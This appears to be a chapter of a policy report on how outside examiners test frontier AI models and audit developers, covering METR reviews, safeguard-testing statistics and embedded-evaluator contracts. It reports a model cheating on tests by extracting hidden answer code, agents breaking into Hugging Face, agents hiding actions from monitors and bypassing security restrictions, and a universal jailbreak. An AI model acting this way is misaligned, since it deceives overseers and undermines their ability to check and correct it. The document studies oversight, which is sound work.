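Even with good elicitation, somebody has to decide what counts as success. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

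| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the examiner discards the four attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so results on a few long tasks can change it substantially. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026), and discarding the cheating left several of the most informative ones with no data.

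None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems but wastes much of the evidence.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the usual rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

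That was a reasonable way for a research group to handle a messy result, but a certifier would have had more trouble. If a standard required a time horizon under 24 hours, Sol would pass under the usual scoring rule and fail under the other two. Even the pass would be doubtful, since the interval around 11.3 hours extends to 40 hours. A workable standard would have to fix the scoring rule in advance and let the examiner answer "we don't know".

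### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test usually consists of many attempts to get something forbidden out of the product. Suppose the examiner makes *n* attempts, all of which the safeguard blocks. If the safeguard really fails with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The examiner can then ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became a surprise. By the usual convention, a surprise is something with no more than a 5% chance of happening, which gives

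(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* attempts without a failure is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. That is about 1% for 300 attempts and about 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound means that a safeguard with a failure rate of 1% would get through 300 attempts without a failure only about one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below 1%. A developer that took the examination ten times with the same inadequate safeguard, and published only the best result, would have about a 40% chance of at least one clean run. The examiner should therefore report every attempt at the examination.

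For very rare harms, the number of tests needed quickly becomes impractical. If people make ten million dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 0.1% lets 10,000 of them through. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the examiner needs three million attempts without a failure. If an expert spends ten minutes grading each attempt, grading them all would take 250 people a year.

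The attempts may also not be independent. An examiner who thinks of 30 ways to ask for something forbidden and rewords each one ten times has made 300 attempts. But if the rewordings of each idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the amount of evidence is closer to 30 attempts than 300, and the bound is nearer 10% than 1%.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they choose what to try. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a filter. An examiner who tries 3,000 phrasings at random has only about a 3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker needs only one, and can then reuse it and share it. UK AISI's testers therefore searched deliberately for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's products instead of sampling requests at random. The useful result of such a search is an account of the skill, time and access the attack took, which can't be converted into a failure rate.

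A test can also differ from ordinary use in ways that nobody intended. For example, a filter might never fail in English but let through one dangerous request in five in another language. If 5% of dangerous requests are in that language and the rest are in English, the overall failure rate is 1%, but a test entirely in English would find no failures. A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

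A safeguard with a perfect test score gives no protection if it isn't switched on. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous content. Anthropic then revised one of its past risk ratings. Tests of how well the filters worked could not have revealed the gap unless somebody also checked where and when the filters were running.

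### Weighing the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public examples of how an examiner gets from evidence to a conclusion. In its reviews of the 2025 report and the Opus 4.6 report, METR judged each major claim on three points. The first was adequacy of information, meaning whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and included what it easily could have. The second was analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supported the claim and the developer was suitably unsure. The third was whether METR agreed with the claim, based on any evidence it had. METR graded each problem as minor, as introducing real uncertainty, or as serious enough to change the main conclusion.

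The Opus 4.6 report, from February 2026, assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning independent actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described eight routes to such a catastrophe and argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions. It found the information sufficient and agreed with the conclusion, but saw significant problems in the reasoning. It fully agreed with Anthropic's assessment of five of the eight routes and mostly agreed on the other three. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from the company's tests.

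METR had two main objections. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so they might have missed other things. Anthropic had also relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, and METR did not trust that survey to detect worrying new abilities. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

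The survey came up again in METR's May review of Anthropic's case on automated research and development. METR criticised the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR said that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not do the work. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the argument inadequate.

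A certifier would have to decide in advance which of METR's judgments counted. Anthropic would have passed in May under a standard that required the risk to be very low, but failed under one that required the developer to show that it was. There is a good case for requiring the developer to show it, because the examiner can't always fill the gaps. In both the February and May cases, METR drew reassurance from what had happened since the model's release. An examiner who had to decide before release would not have had that evidence and would have had to rely more on the developer's own argument.

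The verdict METR published in November is even harder to turn into a pass or fail. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models that existed on July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. A certificate that reported only the low risk would omit the possible threshold crossing, which regulators might most want to know about.

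METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a company-level assessment published on the same day, involved much ambiguous evidence. The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that, on average, AI made them about 12 times as productive. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of model ability had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who used the staff estimates to measure how fast the company was progressing would have got a very different result from the one the index gave.

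### Writing the verdict

Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind those conclusions. The scope should list what the auditor left out and why, including anything the company refused to show. Without this list, readers will assume the auditor looked at everything.

The certificate for a filter might therefore record that in September, two examiners made 3,000 attempts in English to get instructions for cyberattacks from version 4 of a product, with its standard filters running, and that none succeeded. It would also record that they did not test other languages or attacks by a determined expert. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model or the filters or connected the product to new tools. This is too detailed for a product label, but a bank's security department could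 use it.

The developer will usually see a draft so that it can correct factual errors and supply evidence the examiner missed, but this also gives it a chance to argue the verdict down. An early version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic contained 17 minor and 6 significant criticisms, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report, but an outsider might not be able to tell whether criticisms were dropped because the developer fixed the problems or because it lobbied the examiner. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record with an explanation of how the auditors dealt with them.

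Readers also need to know what the developer removed. METR's reviews of both sabotage reports describe the extent of the cuts and assess whether the stated reasons hold up, whether the cuts strike a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing material affects any of METR's disagreements. The Opus 4.6 report had five cuts, and METR thought none of them hid anything that would much improve the public's understanding of the risk.

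Anthropic made much deeper cuts in November. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish accepting that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

### When a verdict expires

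A verdict on an AI product can become wrong even if the model does not change. The developer may loosen a filter or let the model browse the web and send email. A user may build software that makes the model better at long tasks, or someone may publish a new jailbreak. An examiner who tested a chatbot that could only write text does not know what it will do with access to a bank account.

Developers also replace their models quickly. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training two more internal models, known as Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October. By the time METR published its November review of the risk from the July models, there were newer ones to assess. METR's separate assessment of the company in October filled some of the gap, but a certifier that examined models only once a year would have been badly out of date.

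The examiner has to decide how much of an old verdict it can reuse. In November 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similar enough to GPT-5 for its earlier finding of low risk still to apply. It cited the lack of any change in the model's design, training incentives or permitted actions that would matter for the risks it was considering, and it measured the new model's time horizon as a check. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its good behaviour, but METR thought the differences in scale and training were too large for this argument to give strong reassurance.

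Some of the conditions behind a verdict are outside the developer's control, so the verdict can lose its basis even if the product doesn't change. One of the sabotage routes Anthropic considered was that its model might interfere with research at another AI company. METR pointed out that the case against this would be substantially weaker if another major developer began using a Claude model on a large scale, perhaps with poorer safeguards. It wanted Anthropic to list this among the assumptions behind its conclusion.

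Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. An auditor might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine new models and serious incidents as they arise, and use software to watch for changes in filters and other settings. If an important assumption failed, the certificate could drop to a lower level instead of lapsing. Aviation already has a similar rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change must apply to amend its approval.

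Developers adjust their products constantly. A full examination after every adjustment would be impossible, but it is difficult to decide which changes are important enough to require one. If the developer decides, it has a reason to call most changes minor. Accountants have conventions for how large an error must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how much an AI model must change before it needs another examination.

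## Voluntary agreements between developers and outside examiners

METR could question Anthropic's reasoning about risk, and UK AISI could attack OpenAI's safeguards, only because the developers agreed to it. In such arrangements, the contract largely determines what the examiner can find and how much of it the public learns.

Either the developer or the outside examiner can propose an examination. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI allowed an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In October METR published its own proposal for finding out the worst a developer's agents might plausibly do. OpenAI later agreed to something smaller, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

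### What the contract settles

A pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, illustrates what developers and outside examiners have to agree on. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported the main terms. The pilot covered OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as it existed up to July 21. Each nonprofit sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers could not disclose the redactions on their own authority.

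Developers have some reason to be this careful. They worry that an examiner's staff will take secrets to a rival, and attackers may also target the examiner. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A contract can keep a developer's information confidential without letting the developer change the examiner's conclusions. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating developers. Each developer could decide which of its non-public evidence METR would reveal, but none had editorial control over the public report.

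If the work goes badly, neither side can do much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a typical procedure, in which Transluce takes a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives, and finally to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure. An examiner that remains unhappy can say so in its report, or leave. The developer can refuse further access or decline to invite the examiner back, which gives an examiner that hopes to return a reason to complain quietly.

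### From informal pilots to five federal agreements

The first examinations, in 2023, were so informal that METR refused to call its own work an audit. Within two years, outside testing had become a normal part of a launch, at least at OpenAI. The company told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it had worked on testing with several outside bodies, including the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. Under this definition, the examiner starts from a claim made by someone else, usually the developer.

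Governments have also made voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI, and Anthropic also worked with CAISI early on. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of American developers working with it to five. The new agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do joint research with the companies.

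Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, thinks the case for such testing is sound because the public gains nothing from learning about a dangerous cyber ability only after launch. But Carvao objects to the process because Congress has not defined which models CAISI should test, how long a review may take, or how a company could appeal, and nothing protects the reviews from political interference. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take a few days or weeks.

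A developer can in theory withdraw from a CAISI review, but a company that sells to the federal government, or fears regulation by it, may find CAISI harder to refuse than METR. That pressure could bring in developers who would otherwise not take part, though it also makes the lack of written limits more worrying.

### Anthropic's version of the September promise

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside examiner but work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. He committed Anthropic to doing so. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 12 that his company would do the same. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access". These were statements of intent, and CNBC noted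 that they did not specify who would pay, how much access the evaluators would get or to whom they would report.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, six researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can ask METR to remove only information in certain narrow categories, including customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can then disclose what kind of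 material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

Anthropic is building three tiers of outside examiners. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only examiner in the top tier. Anthropic will also embed staff from Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work.

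The company compares the top tier to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, but Anthropic is free to end its arrangement with METR, while a bank can't remove inspectors whose findings it dislikes.

It is also unclear how narrow the grounds for redaction will be in practice. Some of the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's November review of automated research might count as model architecture, but much of it probably would not. METR began that investigation before October, so the review is an imperfect test of the new terms. If Anthropic makes similar cuts to the next review, the permitted grounds will look much broader than they do on paper.

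### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying what happens inside a model. The work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Apollo will send six people for four months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms in his newsletter thezvi, they will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to examine because evidence could contradict each of them. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the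 remaining questions.

Transluce's pilot is shorter, lasting six weeks from early December. Transluce staff will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions.

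METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR can choose its own priorities and experiments and sample versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI tied the assessment to this one run rather than to a fixed number of weeks. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

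Goodfire will use its tools to watch training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right. The work may be useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an examination outsiders could rely on.

The fullest published terms are those for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

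| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers | The quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | A handful of models, with selected tests and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
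| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Grounds for cuts | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
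| What the examiner can say about cuts | What kind of material it removed, and whether the cut was justified | How the cuts affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

The main difference is that METR's staff can look around Anthropic much as an employee would, while assessors at OpenAI start with an agreed list and must request anything else. A list works well for testing known claims, but assessors can only request a document if they suspect it exists. Someone might come across a problem like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters while reading old messages about something else.

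Apollo's rule about conversations could also weaken its reports. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a month. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against a mistaken or malicious remark, but it also lets the company influence whether Apollo can publish some of the evidence that would be hardest to get any other way.

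The restriction on Transluce is more troubling because many of the worst fears about AI agents concern what they might do inside a developer, before anyone outside can use them. Transluce will be able to study an internal-only model and tell the board's committee everything it found, but it can't tell the public. It will publish which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

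### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI says its assessors get some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also told NPR, which produced the report, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Anthropic has said much the same about the lack of standards.

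Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the same NPR report that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it quotes are real.

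The best evidence comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, even though it has an incentive to present its new partnership well. Altman had promised employee-like access, so as of November OpenAI had not kept his promise. The terms for Apollo and Transluce look closer to Anthropic's middle tier than to its top one.

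OpenAI might still keep the promise later, since these are short pilots and some have planned follow-ups. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors, and hopes the pilots will lead to something broader. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission, because such a check is among the easier things for an outsider to do well.

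### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating these contracts, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

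OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, and that it had never dismissed anybody for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say what the breach was.

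The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But the dismissals could harm outside examinations even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside groups, but not what they did wrong, will probably say as little as possible to the next examiner.

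A list of approved employees might help a little with this, because the people on it know OpenAI has permitted the conversation. It doesn't help an employee who has seen something alarming but isn't on the list, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with that person.

The three researchers had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but all three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. Balesni recalls that outside examiners were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

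### The White House Accord

OpenAI has also linked its four agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on September 29, 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord, which President Trump presented at a lunch for technology executives, makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its commitment is to independent assessments of its safety controls.

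The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Congress did not pass it, and it gives no agency the power to fine a signatory that never hires an auditor. A company that falsely claimed to have commissioned an audit might get into trouble for false advertising, but not for breaching the accord.

The accord's wording would make it hard to enforce even if an agency had the power to do so. A company could count as partnering with an evaluator whether it gave six people full access to its office or paid for a two-week review of one product. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, even though they fall well short of what Altman pledged. The accord does give legislators and journalists a public promise to cite against the companies, but they will struggle to show that any company has broken it.

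### What voluntary examination has delivered

Despite these weaknesses, voluntary access has produced most of the detailed public evidence about what happens inside frontier developers. From March 12 to November 5, 2026, METR published eight reviews, evaluations or attack exercises covering Anthropic or OpenAI, in addition to its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. Several were critical, and Anthropic cooperated with a review that rejected its argument about automated research.

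Voluntary agreements can also give examiners early access. METR published the summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the day Anthropic launched the model. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, examiners found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, which it could do without waiting for an agency to write a rule about monitoring systems.

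Voluntary examination can also be fast. METR and Redwood published their account of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened, whereas a new law would have taken much longer to pass. But the investigators had only six days on site, over three visits. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A slower investigation might have been more reliable.

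### Where voluntary schemes break down

The developer can narrow the scope to exclude the most awkward questions. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement, which Mother Jones found, that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR can choose what to investigate within the training run, so it may well find something important there. It will learn much less about problems that arose in other runs, or that people at OpenAI discussed and decided to ignore.

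An examiner also may not get to check the developer's fixes. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test the final version. METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring either. In both cases outsiders found the fault, but the public has to trust the developer, or testers it chose, that the fault is fixed. A contract could easily address this by giving the examiner the right to repeat the successful attacks after the fix.

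Even a good arrangement lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Transluce and OpenAI intend for Transluce to do a longer assessment in 2027, and METR's second assessment at OpenAI depends on agreement about its scope. If the first round of reports is embarrassing, OpenAI could let both plans lapse without breaking a contract, though this would hurt its reputation somewhat.

Some developers don't take part. The eight METR publications cover only two companies. The Frontier Risk Report added Google and Meta, but xAI and Microsoft, which had signed with CAISI, were not among the participants. They may have had innocent reasons, but a simple calculation suggests that the developers with the most to hide will tend to stay out.

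Suppose a developer gains 10 points of reputation by agreeing to an examination and loses 40 if the examiner publishes a bad finding. It will agree only if it thinks the chance of a bad finding is below 25%. If the contract lets it cut the worst evidence, reducing the loss to 20, it will agree if it thinks the chance is below 50%. Looser terms bring in riskier developers, but the public learns less about each of them. This makes OpenAI's restrictions easier to understand, since after Hugging Face it had more reason than most developers to expect bad findings.

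Outside pressure can have the same effect without weakening the report. Suppose the developer also loses 10 by refusing, because customers leave or legislators start asking questions. Agreeing is then worth 20 more than refusing, before counting the effect of any findings, and the developer will accept the strict terms if the chance of a bad finding is no more than 50%. The Hugging Face break-in probably made refusing more damaging for every large American developer, though public attention may fade before the need for examinations does.

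## Standards kept by evaluators, industry, buyers and insurers

A community standard is supposed to make refusing an examination bad for a company's business at all times, not only while the public is angry about an incident. The arrangement needs a body that writes the standard, examiners who apply it, and somebody with leverage who refuses to deal with companies that fail, as shops may refuse to sell kettles without a certification mark. If shops sold unmarked kettles anyway, manufacturers would be free to ignore the standard.

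Many groups are writing AI standards, but fewer can apply them. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It is much harder to name anyone who turns away a frontier developer for failing to meet a standard.

### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

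The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, the RAND Corporation, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, announced AVERI in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI is working on its own auditing standards.

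The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation but no pass mark for models. Evaluators that adopt it answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest. Several organisations have done so voluntarily. In every assessment, SecureBio follows a longer set of practices built on AEF-1.

SecureBio's disclosure on GPT-6 Astra shows what this achieves. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release, and SecureBio reduced its assessment to fit, but it got only four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard lets readers see how rushed the assessment was, but it didn't get SecureBio more time.

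Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio could have refused to work on such terms, but the public would have had no assessment from it. If every competent evaluator refused together, OpenAI would have to choose between waiting and launching without them, and it might well launch.

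*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. It proposes a template that would require reports to disclose all three.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators went further in a September 2026 letter. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety employees. Anthropic's October arrangement with METR comes close to this for one group, but OpenAI's November agreements do not.

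Governments have also issued guidance for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published a best-practice document in July that calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to name the exact configuration they tested, report their uncertainty and withhold details that would help people misuse a model. In June the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss how independent and qualified evaluators should be. This guidance should make reports easier to compare, but an evaluator who follows it can still be given only four days to test a model.

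### What developers and governments have signed

The Frontier Model Forum is the leading developers' industry body. Its report on outside assessments, Frontier Model Forum (2025), says they can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, and supply expertise that the developer lacks. Member companies use such assessments "where appropriate". The report only describes practices, so members can decide that an assessment isn't appropriate without breaking any rule.

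In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at its launch. They asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. The Finnish foreign ministry later counted support from nearly 30 countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the statement isn't binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

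Britain, France, seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) in Paris on November 9. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of testing methods and results. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation.

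The developers' pledge is much weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could sign it without changing anything. The September statement had asked for mandatory testing, so the wording seems to have softened once the companies had to sign it too. The repository may prove more useful than the pledge, because evaluators could use published methods even at developers that promised nothing.

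### What an ISO certificate attests

Some AI developers already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also consider 38 possible controls and justify any it leaves out. An outside certifier checks all this, usually grants a certificate for three years and returns every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

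The certificate attests that the company has such a system and follows it, not that any model is safe. The standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give an attacker, and requires no test to measure that help. One developer might allow its filters to let through 1% of dangerous requests and another 10%. Both could be certified if they recorded the decision, assigned someone to monitor it and acted on the results.

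A good management system still matters, because routine internal checks exist to catch faults like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. The company evidently had that gap despite its certificate, so customers should infer little from a certificate about any particular safeguard. The gap doesn't show that the certifier was careless, because auditors of management systems look at a sample of procedures and records and can easily miss one filter.

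A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025 and applies to the certifiers. It sets out what their auditors must know about AI and how they must conduct audits, so that certificates from different firms mean roughly the same thing. This makes the certification of management systems more reliable, but the certification still does not cover models.

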